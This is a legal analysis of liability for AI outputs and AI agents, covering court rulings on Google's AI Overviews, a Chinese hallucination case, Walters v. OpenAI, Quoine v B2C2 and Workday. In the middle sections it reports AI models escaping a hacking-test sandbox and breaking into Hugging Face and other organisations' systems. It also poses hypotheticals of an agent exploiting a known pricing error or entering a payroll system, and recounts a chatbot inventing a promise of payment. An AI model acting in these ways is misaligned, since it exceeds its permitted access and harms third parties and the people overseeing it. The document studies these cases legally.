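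The publishers obtained most of what they asked for. The injunction bars Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google pointed out that the overviews had since changed, but the court thought nobody could rule out that the algorithms would generate the same claims again. Google said in June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Because the ruling is a preliminary injunction, the publishers can enforce it in the meantime. It awards no damages, which would ordinarily require proof of fault.

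### The same feature in a Berlin court

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described AI Overviews in nearly the opposite way. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks in overviews that listed cheap imitations of its scents by brand name and linked to the sellers. Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it actively controls the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that neither condition was met, because Google did not steer the content of the text and merely created "the technical conditions" for presenting other people's content.

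SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison, argues that the judgments need not conflict. The Berlin overviews largely matched the search results and linked each statement to a source, whereas the Munich overviews contained made-up claims. The legal tests also differed, because a company can make a statement without advertising anything. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the judgments as conflicting and prefers the Berlin view, arguing that search engines have always organised information automatically, so the use of full sentences should not by itself make the operator their author.

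SKW Schwarz is right that both results could stand, but the courts disagree about control. The Munich court held Google responsible for the text because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google did not steer what the same feature produced. Both descriptions are accurate, since Google designs the system but doesn't choose the sentences. Grünecker's objection has some force against the Munich court's point about wording and headings, but much less against its point about invented claims, because an operator can't pass on a statement that nobody else has made. An appeal court that wanted a narrower rule could keep only this second point.

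### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case concerned a promise in an AI application's output. In 2025 a Chinese user called Liang asked the application about a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. He objected, but further answers repeated that the campus was real. One contained a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong, and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service reports that the application generated an acknowledgement of the mistake only after Liang supplied official admissions documents. He then sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claims in January 2026, and according to Gowling WLG, an international law firm, the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

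Liang's argument about the promise failed because a binding promise requires what civil lawyers call an expression of intent, a communication showing that a person means to be legally bound. The court held that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so cannot make one. This explains why the AI had not promised anything, but Liang was suing the company. A vending machine has no legal capacity either, and its owner is still bound to hand over the drink. The court therefore also needed to find that nobody had authorised the AI to make binding promises for the company, a step that Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports more briefly.

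In Hangzhou the company benefited because the court denied that its software had a mind. Critics of intentional framing usually worry that a company will escape liability for the opposite reason, because a court treats its software as having one. The tribunal in *Moffatt* also started from the view that a chatbot is not a person, but concluded that its words were the airline's. The outcomes differ mostly because the rules for misleading statements and promises differ. A company can make a misleading statement without anyone there intending it, but a promise traditionally needs someone who means to be bound, or at least appears to.

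That last qualification provides a better reason for the same result. The test for contracts formed by software is often how a reasonable user would understand the words. Liang should still lose under that test, because few people would believe that a developer was staking 100,000 yuan on an answer about a campus. But a reasonable customer might well believe an airline's chatbot that offered a specific discount on a specific flight. A rule that AI cannot express intent could defeat that customer's claim too, if a court applied it without considering what the company had led customers to expect.

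Liang also claimed that the false information had misled him. The court treated the application as a service and not a product, so under Chinese law he had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused him concrete harm. The court found no demonstrable harm. According to Digital Watch, it also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency, and "pragmatic on accuracy". Liang might have had trouble proving a loss in British Columbia as well, because he challenged the false answer in the same conversation, whereas Moffatt had bought tickets because of one.

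### An accusation that nobody believed

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled against the claimant over a false accusation much like the one in Munich. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and given it a link. Some of the output included a warning that the system could not open the link. Riehl tried again and got a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

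Walters sued for defamation, and the judge rejected the claim on several independent grounds. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew that ChatGPT could produce false information and did not believe the accusation. Walters had to prove at least negligence, but he had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that a careful company would not release a system that produces false accusations. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for operating ChatGPT at all, which is not a negligence standard. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts. Finally, he admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

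None of these grounds depended on who had made the statement, so Walters would still have lost if the judge had treated ChatGPT's output as OpenAI's own.

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich, mainly because the courts had different readers in mind. The Georgia judge considered one sceptical editor who had seen the warnings, while the Munich court considered an average user who reads only the top of a results page. If a less careful editor had believed the accusation and dropped Walters from a programme, the grounds about belief and loss would have been much weaker. The negligence ground would have remained, and it is the most troubling for future claimants because they need evidence about how the company tested its model, most of which the company holds. A lack of evidence about reasonable practice counted against Walters in Georgia, whereas a lack of evidence about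 the chatbot counted against the airline in British Columbia.

### Would different words have changed the result?

Air Canada would probably have lost under any plausible description of the chatbot. The tribunal could have excused the airline only by treating the chatbot as a legal person, which no law allowed. The tribunal relied mainly on the rule attributing the chatbot's statements to the airline, and gave the fault standard less weight than it should have.

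The description mattered far more in Munich. If the court had called the overview a search result, Google would have had to act only on an obvious violation, and it argued that the publishers' complaint had not revealed one. This is close to the case critics of agentive language need, where changing the words changes the outcome. But the court was deciding whether the overview was Google's own statement or a display of other people's statements. It could have written that "the AI summarised the pages" in either case, so readers could not have inferred from the verb which rule applied.

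The Hangzhou court rejected the claim based on the promise under a rule about who can express an intention, and rejected the rest of the case under the fault standard. The Georgia court decided Walters's case on fault, belief and loss, and different wording would not have helped him.

These rulings are harder to apply when a company uses someone else's model as an AI agent. Suppose the bank's AI agent emails the applicant's employer to check her salary and wrongly states that she has defaulted on a debt. The email isn't part of the bank's website, so the tribunal's description in *Moffatt* doesn't quite fit, although a court could easily extend it to messages sent in the bank's name. The Munich court's reasoning is harder to extend because Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to choose between those two reasons for holding it responsible. Here the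 bank chose to use the AI agent, but the developer has more influence over the algorithms. It is better to attribute the statement to the bank, because the employer received it as the bank's and the bank can check its own files before an email goes out.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable. The Munich ruling only orders Google to stop repeating particular claims about two publishers, so it does not have that effect alone. But even an order like this could be expensive for the bank. Its AI agent might send hundreds of emails a week, each worded differently, and the bank would have to make sure none repeated the accusation.

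## When a system "knows" or "intends"

A mental element, such as knowledge or intention, is hard to prove when a program acts overnight and nobody at the company finds out until morning. A court then has to choose a person whose state of mind counts, accept a substitute for a state of mind, or reject the claim. Singapore's highest court faced this choice in a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. American lawyers have been arguing about it since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

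### Ten bitcoin for one ether

B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the list of open offers thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best remaining offers were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades.

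B2C2's software had worked as designed. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin so that the program would have a price to use if the list of offers was empty. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it, so a buyer who knowingly takes advantage of a typing error in the price can't hold the seller to it. If the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over.

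In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges held that the programmer's knowledge was what counted. Their reason was that B2C2's software was "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer wrote, so anyone tracing a trade back to a human mind ends up at the programmer's. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such mistakes. He had foreseen an empty list of offers, but he thought trades at that price unlikely and had chosen it mainly to protect his own company. Quoine lost on the contract claim. (The majority also thought the two customers had made no mistake about the terms, only about whether the exchange would work properly,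 so its discussion of knowledge was partly a second line of defence.)

The majority's rule stops companies from using algorithms to avoid the law of mistake. Two commentators whom the judges quoted had pointed out that this might happen, because a company trading by algorithm never knows about its contracts in time. Under the rule, knowledge acquired later also counts if the person running the program discovers the other side's mistake and lets the program carry on in order to profit.

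Lord Mance dissented. On the trial judge's approach, which the majority largely adopted, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or believed in advance that every trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered that himself at 6.15 the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party. The majority found this kind of test "wholly artificial", because the parties had agreed to trade without a final human check of the terms and the court should not add one.

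### A model whose steps nobody wrote

Boonen's program gave the same output every time, and a person had written the rule that produced that output. The court treated these two properties as one. A language model can have the first without the second, because a developer trains it by adjusting a huge number of numerical settings until its outputs score well, and nobody writes a rule for each case. Most models include some randomness, but even if an engineer removed it and made the model deterministic in the sense of always giving the same output, there would still be no equivalent of Boonen, who chose the number 10 and could explain why.

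Suppose the bank's AI agent buys credit reports, and a supplier's website lists them at two cents each instead of two dollars. The AI agent orders 50,000. Its log includes "this price is probably an error, so order before they correct it". The bank officer told the AI agent to find the lowest price without considering pricing errors, and the engineers who trained the model never thought about credit reports. If either the officer or the engineers count as the "programmer", the bank can probably hold the supplier to the two-cent price.

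The supplier has to prove that the bank knew, and the sentence in the log counts as the bank's knowledge only if an attribution rule makes it so. The law often treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer. A court could extend that rule to software, but it would then have to decide when generated text amounts to knowledge, and such text is not always a reliable record of why a system produced an output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state matters when nobody was involved at the time of contracting. The trial judge in *Quoine* had left the point open. He reasoned that the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it, and for trading software it is the programmer's,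 but that the law would have to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own".

Mance's test works better here because a court can apply it without interpreting the log. Any buyer of credit reports would recognise a price of two cents as a mistake. The test makes contracts somewhat less certain, which matters to professional traders, but a court applying it only undoes the bargain and doesn't find anyone dishonest.

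The majority's rule about later knowledge would also help if the AI agent kept buying for a week and the officer read its report on Tuesday. But the rule also gives her a reason not to read the report. Although the court treats wilful blindness (shutting one's eyes to the obvious) as actual knowledge, an officer who never opens routine reports may not have shut her eyes to anything obvious.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

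The stakes are higher when the mental element belongs to a crime than when the remedy is undoing a contract. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards and was running them in a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to be sealed off. On 9 July the models reached the internet, and two days later they entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. OpenAI did not say until 21 July that its models were responsible.

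Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. It blamed a configuration error, which had left test environments connected to the internet although the models had been told there was no connection.

Some commentators stressed the models' unprecedented autonomy in the Hugging Face incident, while others called the incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI". Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could use either description, but that looks too optimistic given the elements of the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

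### Who accessed, who intended, and what was unauthorised

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other offences require intent to defraud or to cause damage. Another, in section 1030(a)(5)(B), covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage".

*United States v. Morris* (1991), which Cohen and colleagues discuss, is a helpful precedent for prosecutors on who counts as accessing a computer. An appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military networks without further direction from him. A person can therefore access a computer through a program that runs by itself. OpenAI started the models and gave them their task, so a court could well treat the access as OpenAI's.

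Intention is much harder to prove. Morris wrote his program to copy itself from machine to machine, so its entry into other people's computers was deliberate, whatever he expected to happen next. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court found intent adequately alleged where the carmaker had deliberately sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Both defendants meant to reach other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's testers apparently meant the models to stay inside the test.

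Cohen and colleagues rely on the word "recklessly" in section 1030(a)(5)(B). They argue that a company may be disregarding a known risk if it runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the outside world. But in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage. The offence also requires intentional access, which this argument does not establish.

The testers did intend a kind of hacking, because they were testing for it. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one man and kills his neighbour is still guilty of murder. That doctrine wouldn't help a prosecutor here, because the testers had permission to attack their intended targets and so had no guilty intention to transfer.

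As for authorisation, nobody suggests that Hugging Face had agreed to any of this. The difficulty is again what people at OpenAI knew. Justice Department guidance, which Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites, expects prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, when the access happened, the facts that made it unauthorised. If no employee knew where the models were, no employee was aware of those facts. An internal message showing that somebody noticed during the intrusion and let the models run on would change the case considerably. (In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil dispute over AI shopping software, the access allegedly continued after Amazon had expressly refused permission.)

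Hugging Face would face the same problem if it sued under the CFAA. The Act gives a civil claim to anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation", so a claimant has to prove the violation, including its mental element.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advice, sorts future cases by what the human wanted. If a bank officer tells an AI agent to break into the payroll system of an applicant's employer, she is using the agent as a tool, and her guilt is clear. If she instead tells it to confirm the applicant's salary by Friday, whatever it takes, and it breaks in on its own, the firm expects courts to ask whether this was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation, and whether the bank had deliberately avoided finding out how its agent worked. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, the firm thinks intent would be very hard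 to prove. Most disputes will probably arise in the middle case, where the officer did not order the break-in but might have foreseen it. Foreseeability is a weak basis for a criminal conviction, because an officer can foresee that something might happen without knowing that it will, let alone wanting it to.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose model escapes a test and enters someone else's computers can plausibly plead ignorance. This is a good argument for recklessness but a weaker one for intention, since a company that knows its models sometimes escape still doesn't know that a given test will end inside a particular stranger's computers. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

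A federal executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". In this wording, a person acts and the AI is the tool. It fits someone who deliberately uses AI to break into a computer, but it doesn't extend to a company whose software did something that nobody there wanted.

### If the AI agent were an employee

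On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the dangers of rogue AI agents and the liability of their developers, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that senators take any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

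The substitution is effective because it adds two things the real events lacked: someone who intended the break-in, and a relationship that can make an employer answerable for what an employee does at work. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, Ohm thought it difficult to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, particularly for computer crimes that no human intended. He did not conclude that OpenAI is guilty under present law.

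Even if a judge went further and found from the logs that the models themselves intended to break in, that would not be enough to convict OpenAI. Nobody can prosecute or sue a model, and a prosecutor would still need a rule that attributes its intention to the company. The usual rule, vicarious liability, is unavailable because it depends on a wrong committed by a person. The finding might even help the defence, whose lawyers could argue that the court had attributed the intention to the models and not to OpenAI.

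Calling the models tools doesn't solve the problem either. A tool has no intentions, so the court looks to the people using it, and in this case they meant to run a test. "The models hacked Hugging Face" is accurate but names no possible defendant, while "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face using its models" names one but suggests a purpose that nobody has shown. Rewording the facts can't supply the missing intent, so the statute would have to require something else before it could apply here.

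### Two lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone or something else to access them, and of taking data. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

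The Californian wording gives LASST an easier start than the CFAA would, because if OpenAI "caused" the access, it doesn't matter whether the company or the model accessed the system. LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which stops OpenAI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove the "knowingly" element. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's public argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which addresses whose conduct it was but doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

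The complaint has an answer, but it depends on evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that the company knew hundreds of AI agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If LASST can prove that employees knew this before the break-in, it could argue that they knowingly caused whatever followed. OpenAI would presumably reply that knowing the agents were misbehaving is different from knowing that they would enter Hugging Face. LASST wants a court order against further hacking (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The Munich publishers obtained such an order against Google without proving fault, but California's hacking law makes knowledge an element of the wrong.

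California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different grounds. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta sued on 16 November for deception and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards they needed, and wants the company to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices.

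This is a cleverer use of "knowingly". OpenAI's staff certainly knew that they were developing the models and had reduced the safeguards for the test. Bonta can therefore rely on what people knew when they made those choices, and needn't show that anyone knew about the intrusion. But he has to persuade a court that the missing safeguards were necessary. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That answer could help the company if no laboratory has a solution, but it could also hurt, because a risk that everyone has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

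In an earlier letter, a coalition of state attorneys general blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). A court can condemn unwillingness because it is a choice, but inability is a ground for liability only if the company should have recognised it and refrained from running the test.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose to amend the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, while *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described it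 that day as still to come.

In 葉's summary, a developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures against hacking. An operator, 葉 writes, is liable if it knew that its AI agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.

The developer's test would fit the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI can hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring that ability. The whole dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable. Without the phrase "should have known" in the test, a developer that never tested its models would be safer in court than one that did.

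The operator's test, at least as summarised, is less satisfactory. If "recklessly" describes the AI agent, a court would have to find a state of mind in software, which is the difficulty the bill is meant to remove. If it describes the operator, it fits poorly with "knew", because a reckless person is aware of a risk but needn't know that the harm will happen. The bank that told its AI agent to confirm a salary by Friday might be liable on one reading but not the other. Congress could avoid this ambiguity by writing that an operator is liable if it "knowingly or recklessly causes" the damage by running the AI agent.

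### Four rules a legislature could choose

Congress could also keep requiring human intent. This is defensible because a hacking conviction marks someone as a criminal, which seems wrong for a tester who made a mistake. But as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. As companies hand more work to AI agents, a growing share of intrusions may happen without any human intending them, and a company that supervises its agents less would face less risk of criminal liability. Civil claims could fill some of the gap, but not those that, like the CFAA's, require the same mental state as the crime.

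At the other extreme, a deeming clause could treat whoever runs an AI agent as intending whatever it does. This would settle the Hugging Face case, and also the case of the two-cent credit reports if the clause covered knowledge too. But it would treat Anthropic, which had apparently believed its tests were offline, the same as a gang that sends an AI agent out to steal. Legislatures often impose liability without fault, but they usually say openly that fault is unnecessary. Calling the result "intention" would attach the label and penalties of a deliberate crime to what may have been an accident. A presumption of intention that the company could rebut would be fairer, though a company might rebut it easily by showing that it had instructed the agent not to do the act.

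Under a third rule, liability would depend only on whether people were reckless or negligent in deploying the system, as it does for developers under the Hawley–Murphy bill. Courts would then examine decisions that humans made, and could distinguish a company that switched off safeguards from one that was unlucky. Many people will object to imprisoning an executive for carelessness, so Congress might reserve prison for recklessness and impose damages for negligence.

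Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments, their containment measures and the names of those who approved them, and note that such a record can be an effective defence. There is also a practical objection, which is that an outsider such as Hugging Face would have trouble telling whether this had led to better tests or only to better paperwork about the same tests. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable AI company would have done, and few outsiders are better placed to get such evidence.

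Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, suggest a fourth approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. They would instead judge a system's behaviour by an objective standard and hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for reducing the risk. The law already applies objective standards to people. A driver who does her best is still negligent if she drives worse than a reasonable driver would. Mance's reasonable trader is much the same idea applied to a contract.

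Under this rule, the AI agent's conduct falls below the standard because a reasonable person who had to confirm a salary would plainly not have entered the employer's payroll system. Nobody has to determine what the agent "wanted". The rule leaves open whether the bank is liable for the substandard conduct alone or only if the bank was careless too. If the conduct alone is enough, the bank is liable however careful it was, much as employers are for their employees, and the legislature should say so plainly. If the bank must also have been careless, the test adds little to ordinary negligence, and the employer must again look for evidence inside the bank.

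A human standard can also fit AI agents poorly. An agent may detect a pricing error that no human buyer would catch, or miss one that would be obvious to anyone. In the first case, a standard based on people would excuse the bank even if the log showed that the system had flagged the error and ordered anyway. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have done with the information the system had, which is close to what Mance proposed. The log would then be useful evidence, and the court would not have to find that the software knew anything.

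## When software is called an "agent"

The law would be treating a bank's AI agent much like an employee if it made the bank pay for every wrong the AI agent did, however careful the bank had been. Sellers invite that comparison when they call the software an "agent", and some lawyers want courts to take it seriously. Agency law is largely about when one person's act binds another, so calling the software an agent could make it easier to hold a bank to account. It could also give the bank a defence, because a principal isn't always answerable for an agent who ignored the principal's instructions.

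### What a legal agent needs

Consent and control create an agency, but the agent also needs authority to bind the principal to a contract. A purchasing officer has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her employer wants, given what it has told her. She has apparent authority if something the employer said or did, such as making her head of purchasing, leads the supplier to reasonably believe that she may sign. If she has neither, the employer owes nothing unless it later approves the deal, and she may have to compensate the supplier herself.

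Software fits these rules badly too, because to find actual authority, a court would have to decide what the program "reasonably believed". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* rules out computer programs as agents. Its commentary calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and treats a program's malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it.

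Software doesn't become a person by improving, though a judge might consider the comment dated because the drafters wrote it in 2006 and qualified it with "at present". The rule also tends to help whoever is dealing with the software's user. Because an instrument has no authority, the user can't argue that the software exceeded it.

### "Electronic agents"

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate or answer transactions without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of the programs' actions or read the terms.

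In their commentary, the drafters call an electronic agent a "tool" and explain that the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no volition of its own. The term therefore doesn't bring in agency law, and nobody has to prove that the program consented to anything or owed anyone loyalty. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

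The Act provides only that a contract "may" be formed in this way. A similar federal statute from 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Both laws remove the objection that no human was involved, but neither fully settles what happens when the program does something its user told it not to do.

### An order over the limit

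Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to buy 500 credit reports at two dollars each and to spend no more than $1,000. One night, the agent orders 50,000 reports for $100,000, and the supplier's software accepts the order.

If a court treats the AI agent as the bank's instrument, the bank placed the order. The spending limit is only an internal instruction, so the bank owes $100,000 unless another contract rule, such as the law of mistake, helps it.

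If the court takes the word "agent" literally, the spending limit defines the AI agent's actual authority, and the order exceeded it. The supplier would have to rely on apparent authority, pointing out that the bank had given the AI agent an account and payment details. The bank could answer that apparent authority depends on what the supplier believed, and that nobody at the supplier was awake. The supplier could claim against a human purchasing officer for exceeding her authority, but here it has no one else to claim against. Treating the AI as a legal agent could therefore reduce the bank's liability from $100,000 to nothing.

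Many courts would probably find apparent authority anyway, because the bank chose to let the AI agent place orders without human review. But the supplier would have to win a dispute over authority that the bank could not raise if the court treated the AI agent as an instrument. So the word "agent" alone could change who pays, which is what critics of agentive language need to show.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

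The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) used the term "automated system" and avoided "agent" in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a text that national legislatures can enact. Under the Model Law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute such a system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

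A separate provision deals with unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- the person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

If the bank had bought 500 reports every month for years, the supplier should have noticed that an order a hundred times larger was strange, and the bank could escape the order if it too had no reason to expect one that large. A new supplier could hold the bank to the order. The spending limit would matter only if the supplier had reason to know of it. This seems to divide the loss more fairly than either result above and, like the test Lord Mance proposed in *Quoine v B2C2*, doesn't depend on proving what anyone actually knew.

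The provision will be harder to apply to AI agents than to simple ordering software. A bank that deploys an AI agent knows that such systems sometimes do odd things, but not which ones. If that general knowledge is enough, hardly any action is unexpected and the exception would rarely apply. If the bank must have been able to foresee the specific action, much of what an AI agent does over several days could qualify, and the only real limit would be what the supplier should have known. The word "uses" is also unclear when a customer gives the instructions and a technology company's servers work out each step. The Model Law deals only with contracts, so it wouldn't help an applicant whom the AI agent defamed.

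### A software vendor as the employer's agent

American discrimination law has extended liability to a developer through the word "agent". Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that it was only a software vendor and that the statutes did not cover it.

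The federal statutes prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and they define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Mobley first called Workday an employment agency. The court dismissed that claim but allowed him to try again with the word "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024).

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional employment function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated such a function to Workday. The agent was Workday the company, and the software mattered because it showed what the employers had delegated.

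Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet is "not participating" in the choice of whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's software did participate, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday's marketing also helped Mobley, because its website promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward.

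At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be, and that this was "the very gap" that liability for agents was meant to close.

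*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues from a theory of cooperating systems that responsibility lies "downstream", with whoever accepts an output and could have refused it. In hiring, that would usually be the employer. The hypothetical is also a good answer to this argument, because an employer can't refuse a bias that the vendor has hidden from it.

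Lin also wrote that the statutes don't distinguish between delegating to "an automated agent" and to a live human one. Out of context, this sounds as though the software were the agent, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the ruling that way. The difference is important because Mobley would have gained nobody to sue if only the software had been the agent.

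Lin also uses "agent" in a slightly different sense from the Restatement. The Restatement requires the principal to control the agent, whereas Lin observed that the plaintiff had not alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday, and treated this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. That makes sense for a statute against discrimination, but it means that lawyers can't simply apply the ruling to contracts or torts.

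Suppose the bank uses a developer's software to screen applicants for loan officer jobs, and the software ranks those over fifty much lower than equally qualified younger ones. If the developer is merely a supplier, a rejected applicant can sue only the bank. If the developer is the bank's agent under the statute, she can also sue the developer, and the bank remains liable. But if the bank had set the software to reject everyone who graduated before 2000, the developer would be no more an agent than the spreadsheet's maker, because its software would only apply the bank's own rule.

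### Where the Workday case stands

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because being aware of a bad effect is not the same as intending it. The "disparate impact" claims survived. They concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, regardless of intent, so Mobley doesn't have to prove a state of mind at Workday or in its software.

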